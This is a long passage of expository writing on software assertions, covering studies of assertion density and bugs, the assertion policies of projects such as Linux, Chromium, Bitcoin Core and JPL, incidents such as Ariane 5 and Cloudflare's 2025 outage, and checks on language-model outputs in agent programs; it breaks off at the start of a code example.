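It is much easier to measure how much assertions slow a program than to find out how many bugs they prevent. Researchers have mostly counted the assertions in existing code and checked whether the parts with more of them have had fewer bugs. Large software projects have also had to decide what to do with their own assertions, and several have written down their reasons.

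### Assertion density at Microsoft

Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two commercial components whose developers used assertions systematically. For each file, they compared the density of assertions (the number relative to the file's length) with the density of faults. Files with a higher density of assertions had a lower density of faults, and the relationship was statistically significant.

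Ganssle adds in *The Use Of Assertions*, a column for engineers who program devices, that the study covered two releases of each product, with between 100,000 and more than a third of a million lines of code, and counted faults that appeared after release. Judging a chart by eye, Ganssle thought that files with fewer than about 10 to 25 assertions per thousand lines had much higher fault rates, and that the benefit of adding more tapered off at around 50 to 100.

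Ganssle also noticed that the assertions had detected only 6 to 14 percent of the bugs, too few to explain the chart. Even at 14 percent, a file without assertions should be left with 100 bugs for every 86 in a file with them, or about 16 percent more. Assertions may also prevent bugs by showing programmers what the code assumes, but Ganssle suspected that teams who use assertions well are disciplined in other ways too.

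The researchers had evidence for this. Chang reports in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, an article for Microsoft Research, that the engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced, and that this contributed to the result. Dividing by a file's length adjusts for its size but not for who wrote it. The researchers doubted that managers could get the same benefit by making assertions compulsory.

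### Bug fixes in GitHub projects

*Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, a 2015 paper by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, used a much larger sample. The researchers took the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and kept the 69 to which developers had added at least ten assertions. These projects had 35 million lines of code, and 4.6 percent of their methods contained an assertion. The researchers excluded test files and counted a bug whenever the description of a code change included a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error".

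The study's main model estimated the odds that a method or similar block of code had ever needed a bug fix. It covered 909,421 of these blocks and controlled for how many lines had been added to each and how many developers had worked on it. Each additional assertion was associated with about 7.6 percent lower odds of a fix. For example, if 30 percent of similar methods have needed a fix, the corresponding figure for methods with one more assertion is about 28 percent. Among the 14,432 methods with at least one assertion and at least one fix, additional assertions were associated with almost no difference in the number of fixes.

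Assertions also explain very little of the overall variation. Adding the number of developers to the model reduced its deviance, a measure of how badly it fits the data, by 8.6 percent of the starting value. The number of lines accounted for 2.7 percent and assertions for 0.08 percent. (The paper's text gives 1 percent for assertions, but the figures in its table work out at less than a tenth of that.)

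The main model in Casalnuovo and colleagues' study gives every assertion in a method the same estimated effect on whether the method has ever had a bug. It therefore cannot separate the first assertion from the fifth, and it gives little support to their conclusion that the first assertion matters and later ones hardly do.

The figure of 7.6 percent could be too high or too low. The researchers read 96 bug-fixing changes in Linux and the database MySQL and found that in 48 of them the developer had added an assertion to support the fix. For example, one developer stopped MySQL from reading past the end of a block of memory and added an assertion that later reads would stay inside it. Such a method has an assertion because it had a bug, which makes assertions look less useful than they are. But developers who added assertions had also usually made a larger share of the changes to that method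 and had more experience with it than those who didn't. The model controls for how many people worked on a method but not for how well they knew it, which makes assertions look more useful. These data don't show which bias is larger.

Casalnuovo and colleagues split the 14,432 methods by their number of developers. Among methods that more people had worked on, each additional assertion was associated with about 4.6 percent fewer fixes. They found no significant effect among methods with fewer developers. This difference is harder to explain by experience alone, and the researchers suggest that assertions help developers communicate. That fits Cro's story of the second programmer, although the assertion she trusted was wrong.

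Kochhar and Lo (2017) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, using 185 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation and the same controls. Each assertion in a method was associated with about 3 percent lower odds that the method had any bug fix, and with 1.3 percent fewer fixes among methods that had at least one. Again, developers who added assertions knew the code better. The median developer who added one to a method had made half of the changes to that method, compared with a third for those who hadn't.

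Java disables assertions by default, so many of the assertions behind the Java result probably never ran in production. If they reduced bugs at all, they probably did so during testing or by informing people who read the code.

### Two telecom systems

In *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code*, Counsell, Hall and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two Java systems from a London telecom company. They presented the work at a workshop in 2017 and posted it online in 2021. To identify defective methods, they matched each fix in the company's bug records to the code change that made it, then traced back to the earlier change that introduced the bug.

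| | Methods with an assertion | Defective | Methods without | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System one | 1,232 | 8.69% | 9,272 | 8.74% |
| System two | 1,589 | 13.78% | 10,449 | 11.23% |

In the first system, assertions made no difference. In the second, methods with assertions were defective more often, by a margin that chance would not easily produce. Methods with several assertions were defective more often than methods with one in the first system, and less often in the second.

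This apparent failure to replicate is weak evidence because the comparison doesn't control for size. Longer methods in both systems tended to have more assertions and presumably more bugs, which could hide a benefit. More importantly, Counsell and colleagues examined test classes, which a company uses to test its product and doesn't ship to customers. An assertion in a test states the result the tester expects. Casalnuovo and colleagues had excluded test files because assertions there serve a different purpose. The telecom figures are therefore of little use for judging assertions in delivered code.

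### Writing assertions and leaving them on

None of these studies compares programs running with assertions enabled to programs running with them disabled. The researchers counted assertions in the source code, whether or not the release build included them. By this measure, SQLite has thousands of assertions, although its users run almost none of them.

The studies also can't rule out that careful developers both write more assertions and make fewer bugs. Suppose one programmer writes 20 assertions per thousand lines and leaves 2 bugs, while a hastier colleague writes 2 assertions and leaves 6 bugs. Assertion density would predict bugs very well across their files, even if deleting every assertion left the number of bugs unchanged. The evidence on experience from Microsoft, GitHub and Apache supports this concern. *How the Experience of Development Teams Relates*, which draws on 12 projects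 and a survey of 57 developers, also suggests a link between a team's experience and the density of assertions in its tests.

A better study would assign assertions at random, for example to half the files in a project, and ship each release with the checks on for some users and off for others. Counting bug fixes would still be a poor way to judge the result. Enabled assertions alert developers to bugs, so a project that leaves them on may record more fixes because the checks are working.

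### Bug reports from EPICS and tests at Mozilla

EPICS is a set of programs for controlling large scientific equipment such as particle accelerators. In April 2008 its maintainers discussed whether to start setting `NDEBUG` in optimised builds. In *Re: NDEBUG*, a message to the developers' mailing list, Johnson (2008) opposed the change because the project received "quite a few bug reports from assertions firing". Anyone who doubted this could search the users' mailing list for "assert".

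This supports the second premise of the lifejacket argument, that some bugs survive testing. But Johnson gave no count and did not say how often the assertion itself was wrong or what the laboratories lost because of the halts.

He agreed to disable very slow checks in production, such as one that makes sure the same thread locks and unlocks a shared resource. But he wanted a switch for them that was separate from the compiler's optimisation setting. If developers had to turn optimisation off to run the checks, they would find it hard to recognise bugs that optimisation had caused.

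Mozilla's developers, by contrast, left most assertions out of release builds of the Firefox browser because they would slow it down, as Baron (2013) explains in *Why debug builds (and assertions) are important*. In debug builds, a new assertion failure makes most kinds of automated test fail, even if the test was meant to check something else.

Like Bright, Baron argues from aircraft safety, but he uses it to defend assertions in testing. In 1979 an engine fell off an American Airlines plane during take-off. The plane should have survived that, but the engine also damaged hydraulic lines. Part of the wing then retracted, and the plane rolled over and crashed. Baron wants software in which no single mistake leads to disaster, and he uses assertions to find the first mistake in such a sequence. If the browser can survive one mistake, a failed assertion is often not worth a crash in front of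 a user. But the developers then learn only about mistakes that their tests trigger.

### Bitcoin Core and a message that stops every machine

Bitcoin Core is the main program for running a node, one of the computers that together maintain the Bitcoin payment network. sipa (2014), in *[discussion] Dealing with assertions and optional consistency checking*, wrote that the program would not compile with `NDEBUG` set, so its assertions were always enabled. Developers were therefore reluctant to add an assertion where an outsider might be able to trigger it.

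Nodes pass messages on to one another, so a message that makes an assertion fail could shut down the whole network if nodes relay it before they stop. Gray's spare machine would not help, because it would receive the same message. sipa proposed replacing the assertions with checks that would be off by default in release builds but that users could turn on at startup. He expected developers to write more checks if a mistaken one could not crash the network, and Abrahams had made a similar argument in the 2008 newsgroup.

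Another developer, laanwj, objected that assertions regularly exposed corrupted databases, and that a node running on corrupted data could harm its owner or the network. He also worried about losing bounds checks, because an attacker who can write outside an array may be able to do much more harm than one who can only stop a node. A third, jgarzik, pointed out that programmers sometimes use assertions for conditions whose failure is not a bug, such as having enough disk space, and that this had happened in Bitcoin.

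They roughly agreed on two levels, mandatory and optional, and the project has since adopted something similar. Its current developer notes reserve `assert` for conditions whose violation makes it unsafe to continue, and these checks stay on in every build. For conditions whose violation the program can safely survive, developers write `Assume`, which stops a debug build on failure but lets a production build continue. Production builds still evaluate the condition, so they keep any side effects it has.

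### Warnings in Linux and crashes in Chromium

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Linux kernel developers have two main families of check for conditions that should be impossible. `BUG` kills whatever the kernel was doing and can bring down the machine. `WARN` records a message showing how the kernel reached that point, then lets it continue.

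The kernel's current coding guidelines ask developers not to add new uses of `BUG`. The guidelines tell them to use `WARN` instead, preferably in a form that reports only the first failure, and to recover where they reasonably can. Developers may still use `BUG` for serious internal corruption, but they need a good justification.

The maintainers give two main reasons. When `BUG` kills a task in the middle of its work, the task may still hold locks that other parts of the kernel are waiting for. The machine can then freeze before it saves a report, so the developers lose the information the check was supposed to provide. The maintainers also think a machine's owner should decide whether it crashes. Owners can turn on `panic_on_warn`, which makes any warning halt the machine. A company with thousands of interchangeable servers might do this, while somebody with one laptop probably wouldn't.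 Linux's default is in effect C++26's observe semantic, and the owner can change it to something like enforce.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has moved toward keeping assertions enabled in production. `CHECK` stops the program in every build when its condition is false, while `DCHECK` normally runs only in builds for developers and testers. Older guidance recommended `DCHECK` for ordinary use and `CHECK` for security problems. The current guidance prefers `CHECK` and keeps `DCHECK` mainly for conditions that are too slow to test in production. The developers reason that a browser in an unexpected state may expose its user to an attack, and that crash reports help them find bugs that their tests missed. They have also worked to make `CHECK` very fast.

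Chromium's developers also advise against writing code to handle a failed check, because that would imply the condition can fail. Meyer's rule forbids this too, but Linux developers break it whenever they write `WARN` with recovery code.

### Assertions on the way to Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote the flight software for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012. Its coding rules at first required an assertion in every function of more than ten lines. JPL later replaced this with a minimum assertion density of 2 percent, both in each module and overall, and the finished software reached 2.26 percent. The engineers justified the rule with evidence that code with more assertions has fewer remaining defects. That evidence is correlational, so a programmer who adds weak assertions only to reach 2 percent may gain very little.

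JPL had disabled assertions after testing on earlier missions, but it kept all of them enabled in flight on Curiosity. By default, a failed assertion put the spacecraft into a safe state, in which it waited while engineers on Earth looked for the cause. This is possible during most of a mission, since a delay usually does no harm to a spacecraft cruising towards Mars or a rover parked on the surface.

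A spacecraft can't wait for instructions from Earth while it is landing. The parachute opened about three minutes before touchdown, and a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so the landing was over before anyone there could have responded to a problem. "All" presumably includes the assertions that ran during those minutes, but keeping a check enabled is a separate decision from halting when it fails. If an assertion about a camera setting fails during the descent, the software should log the failure and carry on. If an assertion about the fuel supply fails, the software might switch control to the second computer, provided that computer is ready. JPL's safe state was only the default response, which allows such exceptions.

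In his column *Assertive Testing* (2015), JPL researcher Holzmann recommends the same policy to ordinary programmers. He compares disabling assertions before delivery to removing a car's seatbelts and airbags after the crash tests. He also suggests some easy checks, such as asserting that a loop never exceeds, say, a thousand times the programmer's most generous guess at the number of iterations, which catches infinite loops. If a few such comparisons would overload a program, he thinks it is already running too close to its limits and needs restructuring.

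Holzmann also says that Microsoft does not disable its assertions in Office, though Hoare's account was more mixed. The seatbelt comparison works well for JPL, because the safe state protects the spacecraft much as a seatbelt protects a passenger without stopping the car. An assertion that just ends the program does not protect a user with unsaved work.

### What separates the rules

These projects disagree in large part because a halt or a wrong result has different consequences in each. Some of the entries below follow from the projects' own explanations, and others are judgements about what each program does.

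| Program | Who bears the cost of a halt | Is a restart possible? | Can a wrong result be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Everybody using the machine | Yes, but unsaved work is lost | Often not, once it is on disk |
| Chromium | Usually one person | Yes, within seconds | Not if an attacker has stolen data |
| Bitcoin Core | Possibly the whole network | Not while the same message keeps arriving | Hardly ever, once a payment is settled |
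| EPICS | The laboratory | Usually | Depends on the equipment |
| Curiosity, cruising or parked | The mission, which loses time | Yes, after diagnosis from Earth | Not always |
| Curiosity, landing | The whole mission | No | No |

The first two columns determine *S*, the harm from stopping, in the inequality from Hoare's side of the debate, and the last column affects *C*, the harm from continuing. Chromium has a small *S*, since a crash often closes only one tab, and a potentially very large *C*, so its preference for `CHECK` is consistent with the inequality. For the kernel, *S* varies so much between a laptop and a server farm that it makes sense to let the owner decide. In Bitcoin Core both can be very large, so the developers have to consider each condition separately instead of applying a single rule to all assertions.

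These differences don't explain everything. Firefox and Chrome do the same job for the same kinds of people, but Mozilla's developers left most of their assertions out of releases in 2013, and Chromium's developers now keep most of theirs. Baron's reason was speed, so *k*, the slowdown from running the checks, probably explains much of the contrast. Johnson's argument for EPICS doesn't depend on any of the three columns either. He wanted the bug reports, which a check that logs its failure and continues could also have provided.

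Both Bitcoin Core and Chromium have ways to deal with wrong assertions, which raise *f*, the number of false alarms. For Bitcoin Core, sipa suggested making new checks optional at first and making some mandatory after a few releases. Chromium's developers can add a check that reports failures from users' machines without crashing the browser, then make it fatal once the reports stop.

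## What failure reports show

Project rules record what developers expect to happen when a check fails. Three incidents with good first-hand accounts show what did happen: the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025, and the gawk bug that Arnold Robbins had tracked down a month earlier. In all three, at least some copies of the program detected the error, so we can ask what would have happened without the check or if the program had responded differently.

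### Ariane 5's unprotected conversion

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996), traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure which way it is pointing and how it is moving. One was active and the other was a backup ready to take over, with the same hardware and software.

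The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One part converted the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so about 30 seconds after lift-off the number was too large to fit, and the conversion raised an exception.

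For every exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure, save a record of it, and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

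The developers knew that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the unit's workload below 80 percent of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was correct for Ariane 4, but Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. In terms of the inequality from Hoare's side of the debate, the developers saved *k*, the processing needed to run a check, because they believed that *p*, the number of times a bug would trigger it, was zero, but *p* rose when the rocket changed.

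The calculation also had no purpose after lift-off, because it was meant to align the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that engineers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the developers kept the feature so that the two rockets could share software.

If nothing had detected the error, the unit would have put a meaningless number into a calculation that no longer mattered. The rocket would probably have flown on, provided nothing else used the number. The failure is a real counterpart to the hypothetical harmless division by zero in the 2008 newsgroup thread. Protecting the conversion, as the developers had done for the other four variables, would presumably have saved the rocket too.

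Stopping only the alignment task when the exception occurred would also have prevented the failure, because the measurements would have continued. Lions and colleagues wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", since a unit restarted in flight can't work out the rocket's orientation again. They recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, and that an exception affect only the task in which it occurs, where feasible.

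The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which a working spare can cover. This design error was one of Gray's Bohrbugs, and it disabled both units within the same fraction of a second. Continuing to send estimates is also risky, because a unit with a real hardware fault might send bad ones while a good spare went unused. One compromise would be to let a unit shut itself down only while the other is still working. On this flight, the standby would then have shut down and the active unit would have kept running.

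### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, a two-page magazine article on the lessons of Ariane, blamed reuse without a specification rather than the developers, who had reason to think the check they removed was unnecessary. In Eiffel, they wrote, the conversion routine would have had a precondition such as `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They asked whether this would have prevented the crash and answered "probably yes", for three reasons. Testers could have turned the assertion on and might have caught the error. The assertion could also have stayed on in flight, though they conceded it probably wouldn't have, given the limits on computing time. Most importantly, any competent quality team would have compared every call with every precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 violated this one.

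Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for American fighter aircraft, disputed all three in a draft he posted that July, *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (Garlington, 1997). He pointed out that the quality team would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to notice anything, and the partners had deliberately left it out. The team would also have had to pick out one precondition among a great many and trace the calculations behind it. Before that, somebody would have had to write the precondition, for a value that the developers thought was safe. Even the sample precondition written after the crash set no lower limit, so it would have missed a large negative number, which would have overflowed in the same way.

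The tests would have missed the problem because of the same missing data. The unit's supplier could have run Ariane 4's trajectory repeatedly without making the assertion fail. A full simulation with the real units and the new trajectory would have exposed the problem, as Lions and colleagues also found, but it would not have needed an assertion because the guidance unit's shutdown would have been obvious.

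Garlington's most important objection to leaving the assertion on in flight was that Jézéquel and Meyer did not discuss what should happen when it failed. The exception already served as a working check on the conversion. A failed precondition would have raised an exception a moment earlier, and the specification would have required the same shutdown.

Jézéquel later collected comments on the dispute. Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, agreed that the crash was a good example of why interfaces need clear requirements. But he found the claim that Eiffel would have prevented it "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before using it somewhere new. This is a much weaker claim than "probably yes" and easier to defend.

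Ladkin (1998), a specialist in accident analysis, reviewed both papers and classed the failure as a requirements error. He thought Garlington was broadly right about the argument, but his own conclusion was closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's. He thought programmers should have to document the range of values they assume. If the programming language had forced them to write "no handler" beside the unprotected conversion, the gap would at least have been visible to the people examining the system's safety. Lions and colleagues give this some support, writing that a declaration of the unit's limits would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a declaration could be an assertion or a sentence in a manual.

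The crash is therefore a good reason to write assumptions down, especially before reusing code. It is poor evidence for either keeping assertions enabled or disabling them. A live check started the shutdown, but the developers had also removed protection that would probably have saved the rocket, and the harm came from a rule that treated an error in a useless calculation as if a sensor had broken.

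### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model needs a file listing which features, or traits of a request, to use.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble on 18 November began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that produced the feature file then started returning duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the program that read the file had set aside memory for 200. The new file contained more than 200.

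The program checked the limit and produced an error. In Rust, a routine that can fail returns either a value or an error, and `unwrap` takes out the value. If there is an error instead, `unwrap` panics, which stops the running thread. It is in effect an assertion that no error has occurred. The first line below is a simplified version of the faulty code, and the rest is an alternative:

```rust
features = read_features(file).unwrap();   // panics if the file is too big

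match read_features(file) {
    Ok(new)  => features = new,
    Err(why) => alert_engineers(why),      // keeps the old features
}
```

Visitors to customers' sites began to see error pages at 11:28 by Cloudflare's timeline, or 11:20 by its summary. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of its machines had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's machines, happened to go down too. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the database from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had installed an old one and most traffic was flowing. The serious disruption had lasted about three hours, though Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, puts it at about two hours and ten minutes.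 The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling program to a new one at the time, and the same file caused different failures in each. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, but customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. At 13:05 the engineers moved two of the affected services back to the old version because the bug did less harm there.

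This is unusually good evidence because the same bug hit two versions of a program on the same day and in the same network, and the new version stopped while the old one carried on. Carrying on was clearly better for customers who ignored the scores. For the others, the failure was silent and might have lasted for days if the new version hadn't been failing so visibly. Cloudflare doesn't say how many customers were in each group or explain how the old version handled the file, so we can't compare the total harm.

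In a language without Rust's protections, removing the limit altogether could have let the extra features overwrite other data.

### Tornow's defence of the crash

Dominik Tornow, who writes as dtornow, defends the decision to crash. He argues that a failed assertion reveals a failure that has already happened, rather than causing one. Nobody can predict what the program will do after that, whereas every large system must already be able to handle a crash. To show the danger of continuing to run, he cites Cloudbleed, a 2017 incident in which a memory error made Cloudflare's servers leak private data while they kept answering requests. A check that stopped the servers would have contained the leak. In his view, the mistake in November was that the system couldn't recover from the crash.

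The argument against Tornow is that the program should have rejected the oversized file and kept the last good one. He accepts that most engineers would treat the file as an ordinary error to be handled, and Cloudflare agrees with them. In its first report, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and *Code Orange* says that the program should have fallen back on validated defaults instead of panicking. Even if the bot filter failed, the surrounding program should have let traffic through with a passable score.

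Khlebnikov and Lakos's distinction between assertions and input validation settles most of this. Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to running machines, so the file was input, even though no one outside the company had touched it.

Tornow's argument also depends on the program being in an unknown state. In Cloudbleed it was, because the memory error had already happened. In the November crash, the program apparently detected the problem while it was still reading the file, so there was good reason to trust everything except the file. Restarting wouldn't have helped, since the program would have read the same file again. Any recovery would have needed an older file, and a program with access to one could have used it instead of crashing.

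Tornow is right that rejecting the file is not the same as ignoring the error. The rejection has to alert somebody, because if the program quietly kept its old features for a month, it would miss new kinds of bot and nobody would know why. With an alert in place, the machines would have accepted the good files that morning, rejected the bad ones, and used slightly outdated features until an engineer repaired the query.

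Stopping can also weaken security. Tornow contrasts a few hours offline with leaked data, but some organisations avoided the outage by routing their traffic around Cloudflare, and so lost its filters. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, published questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. The harm from stopping, *S* in the inequality, should include the risks of such workarounds.

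On 5 December a second bad configuration change took down 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. By the following spring, according to Cloudflare, its programs kept the last good configuration if they couldn't read a new one. If there was no earlier configuration to keep, they let traffic through or blocked it, whichever the engineers had judged less harmful for that service. Configuration changes now spread gradually, so a bad one should reach only a small share of traffic before the system withdraws it.

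Cloudflare also forbade `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts. This rule would have prevented the November crash, but it is stricter than the incident justifies. Some errors can occur only if the program has a bug, and the earlier objections to defensive code apply to code that handles them.

### gawk with and without assertions

When Robbins asked the Unix history list whether to stop setting `NDEBUG`, he worried that setting it kept users from finding and reporting bugs. Two days later he thanked those who replied and said he would enable assertions in gawk's next release.

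He doesn't say in his messages what the bug did to users whose copies had no assertions, but an earlier gawk bug gives a better idea. In November 2017 a user reported that version 4.2.0 corrupted function arguments, the values a script passes to its functions. Andrew Schorr, a gawk developer, ran the user's script, and his copy stopped at a failed assertion on line 350 of `field.c`. He wondered why the user hadn't seen this, then realised that the user's copy would not have had assertions compiled in.

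The check gave the developer a line number, whereas without it the user got wrong data and had to work out that gawk was at fault. Stopping does little harm in a program like this, because the input file is still there and the user can run the script again after a fix. If gawk printed a warning and continued, the developers would still get their report, but people often feed gawk's output straight into another program, which would then use the corrupted values.

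A failed assertion doesn't always give developers enough information to diagnose the bug. In 2019 a Windows user sent screenshots of one, and Robbins replied that he couldn't work from screenshots and needed a script that reproduced the bug. In the 2025 discussion, Dan Cross complained that `assert` reports only that a condition was false and preserves none of the surrounding program state. Ori Bernstein answered that a core dump, a saved copy of the program's memory, preserves more than most other methods. That is true for a developer at the same machine, but a user may not know how to make a core dump or may not want to send a stranger the private data in it.

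### Why crashes dominate the record

Gawk users on Unix may have had the same bugs as those on Windows without being notified, so the larger number of failed-assertion reports from Windows does not show that gawk was less reliable there.

Collections of software failures have the same bias. A crash has a time, a message and annoyed users, whereas a wrong result may have none of these, and anyone who notices it may blame the data or themselves. An invented example shows how misleading the records can be. Suppose 1,000 bugs occur in programs that halt, and 1,000 similar bugs occur in programs that carry on. Each halt costs £1,000, and users report 900 of them. In the programs that carry on, 700 bugs do no harm and 300 each produce a wrong result that costs £10,000, but people notice only 30 of these results.

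| | Recorded loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that halt | £900,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Programs that carry on | £300,000 | £3,000,000 |

The records make halting look three times as expensive as carrying on, when it is really a third as expensive.

Averted disasters are even harder to see. No famous report describes a guidance unit that detected a broken part, shut itself off and handed over to a healthy spare. If a check had stopped Cloudflare's servers in 2017 before they leaked anything, the public would have known only about an outage, and someone might now cite that outage as an argument against assertions.

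But the record also leaves out harmless errors, which would be evidence for carrying on. If Ariane 5's units had ignored the overflow, the launch would probably have succeeded and no board would have investigated it. We therefore can't correct the bias simply by assuming that silent failures are worse than they look. Neither the 700 harmless errors in the example nor the 270 unnoticed wrong results would appear in the record, and a different guess about their proportions would reverse the answer.

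Failure reports are still good evidence of how a particular failure happened. Lions and colleagues had the memory contents of both recovered units, and simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure. Such reports can't provide a rate, such as the share of failed checks that prevent harm. The two versions of Cloudflare's program and the two copies of gawk in 2017 come closest to a fair comparison, because in each case the same bug affected a program that stopped and one that didn't. Even in these cases, the silent failure may be on record only because the other program stopped.

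## What studies of checked model outputs found

Ariane's guidance units, gawk and Cloudflare's traffic program all behaved as their code specified, but no code specifies what a language model will reply, and the reply can change from one run to the next. A program that depends on some property of the reply therefore has to check for it.

Suppose the bank uses a model to deal with messages about fees. The program sends the model a customer's message and three permitted actions, `explain_fee`, `refund_fee` and `pass_to_staff`. It then carries out whatever the model chooses:

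```python
reply = json.loads(ask_model(message))   # error if the reply isn't valid JSON
run(reply["action"], reply["amount"])
```

The first line checks that the reply is in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Nothing checks that the action is one of the three, that the customer paid a fee, or that the refund is no larger than the fee. If a customer asks for a £2 fee back and the model replies with a refund of £200, the program pays £200.

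### Comparing the checks a program has with the checks it needs

These two lines are a call site, a place where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, which are programs that let a model choose actions such as editing a file or running a command. The 40 systems contain 13.4 million lines of code in total and include the coding assistants Codex and Gemini CLI.

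Anyone can read code to see which checks it contains, but a missing check leaves no trace. A programmer who reads the bank's two lines may never think of a refund limit. Weng and colleagues therefore reconstructed two contracts for each job that a call site does. They used four agents, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricted what each could see:

1. A specification agent reads the code and describes what the call is for, but not how the program does it. For the bank, this might be "choose a permitted response to a complaint about a fee, and the amount of any refund".
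2. A derivation agent sees only that description. It lists ways the call could go wrong and proposes conditions that would prevent them. These form the expected contract.
3. An extraction agent sees only the code and lists the conditions that the program imposes. These form the implemented contract.
4. A comparison agent decides whether the program satisfies each expected condition.

The derivation agent may include a condition only if it can give an example of a failure the condition would prevent. The condition must also accept every legitimate reply and not repeat another condition. Some conditions apply before the call, some to the wording of the request, and some to the reply. If a condition needs a check in code, asking the model to respect it isn't enough.

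Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled disagreements. The two agreed very often, partly because nearly all the items were correct. Cohen's kappa, which can be low in such cases even when reviewers usually agree, was a moderate 0.60 for the expected contracts.

The expected contract is still an opinion about what a program ought to check. The procedure shows that a failure is possible, not that it is common, so a developer might reasonably decide that some conditions aren't worth enforcing.

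### Checks on form and checks on meaning

One reply can contain several outputs, such as an action and an explanation. Weng and colleagues traced 917 outputs through the programs and found that 48 percent either determine what the program does next (control flow) or run as code (execution). Most of these outputs take effect without a person seeing them first.

Only 26 of the 492 call sites that the researchers could score, or 5.3 percent, satisfy their whole contract, and 63 percent of the expected conditions are unmet, although code checks something both before and after the call at 82 percent of call sites.

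The 5.3 percent sounds worse than it is. If every condition had an independent 37 percent chance of being met, a site with four conditions would meet all of them only about 2 percent of the time. The 63 percent is a better guide to the typical site, and it consists mostly of incomplete checks:

| Result for the expected condition | Share |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% |
| Checked only for some values, cases or paths | 39% |
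| No corresponding check | 15% |
| Program permits what the condition forbids | 5% |
| Checked too late or too weakly | 4% |

Conditions on the reply go unmet most often, at 72 percent. When programs check replies, they mostly check or repair the form. The researchers counted 557 pieces of code that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply, 479 that handle errors or try again, and only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range. The bank needs this last kind of check for its action and its refund.

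A check on the form of a model's output can be unreliable, as it is in STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles. STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No", but it rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case or declines to answer, STORM approves the topic.

Programs also leave conditions in the prompt that code could easily test. The researchers found 268 such conditions on the form of the output across 27 systems. The TradingAgents prompt, for example, specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

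Developers are only slightly more careful where a model's reply controls the program. At those sites, 61 percent of expected conditions are unmet, compared with 66 percent at other sites.

### Which missing checks led to failures

Weng and colleagues then asked which of the 1,697 unmet conditions could lead to a security problem. They ruled out 83 percent, often because the condition concerned something before the reply or because a later check would catch the bad value. In the rest, they found 60 weaknesses that a missing condition had caused or made worse, and they triggered failures from 38 of them in tests. Enforcing the missing conditions in code stopped all 38 failures but left some risk in 15 cases, sometimes because only a judgement about meaning could separate good replies from bad ones.

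This is good evidence that the missing checks would have worked, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur, because the researchers set out to cause them, trying up to ten versions of a request on a single model. They also excluded 132 unmet conditions whose only effect would be a failed run or a poorer result, so we can learn little from the study about ordinary silent failures, such as a wrong explanation of a fee.

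Of the 22 weaknesses the researchers couldn't trigger, 15 were untriggerable because the model or the service running it would not produce the bad value. A team that relies on this could lose its protection by changing models, even if its own code stays the same.

### Trying again after a failed check

Unlike rerunning code that has a Bohrbug, asking a model again may produce a better reply, particularly if the program sends back a description of the error. Most systems for checking model outputs therefore start with a retry when a check fails.

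An early example was an addition to DSPy, a framework for writing programs that make several model calls. Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, introduced a hard form, `Assert`, and a soft form, `Suggest`. The bank might have used them like this:

```python
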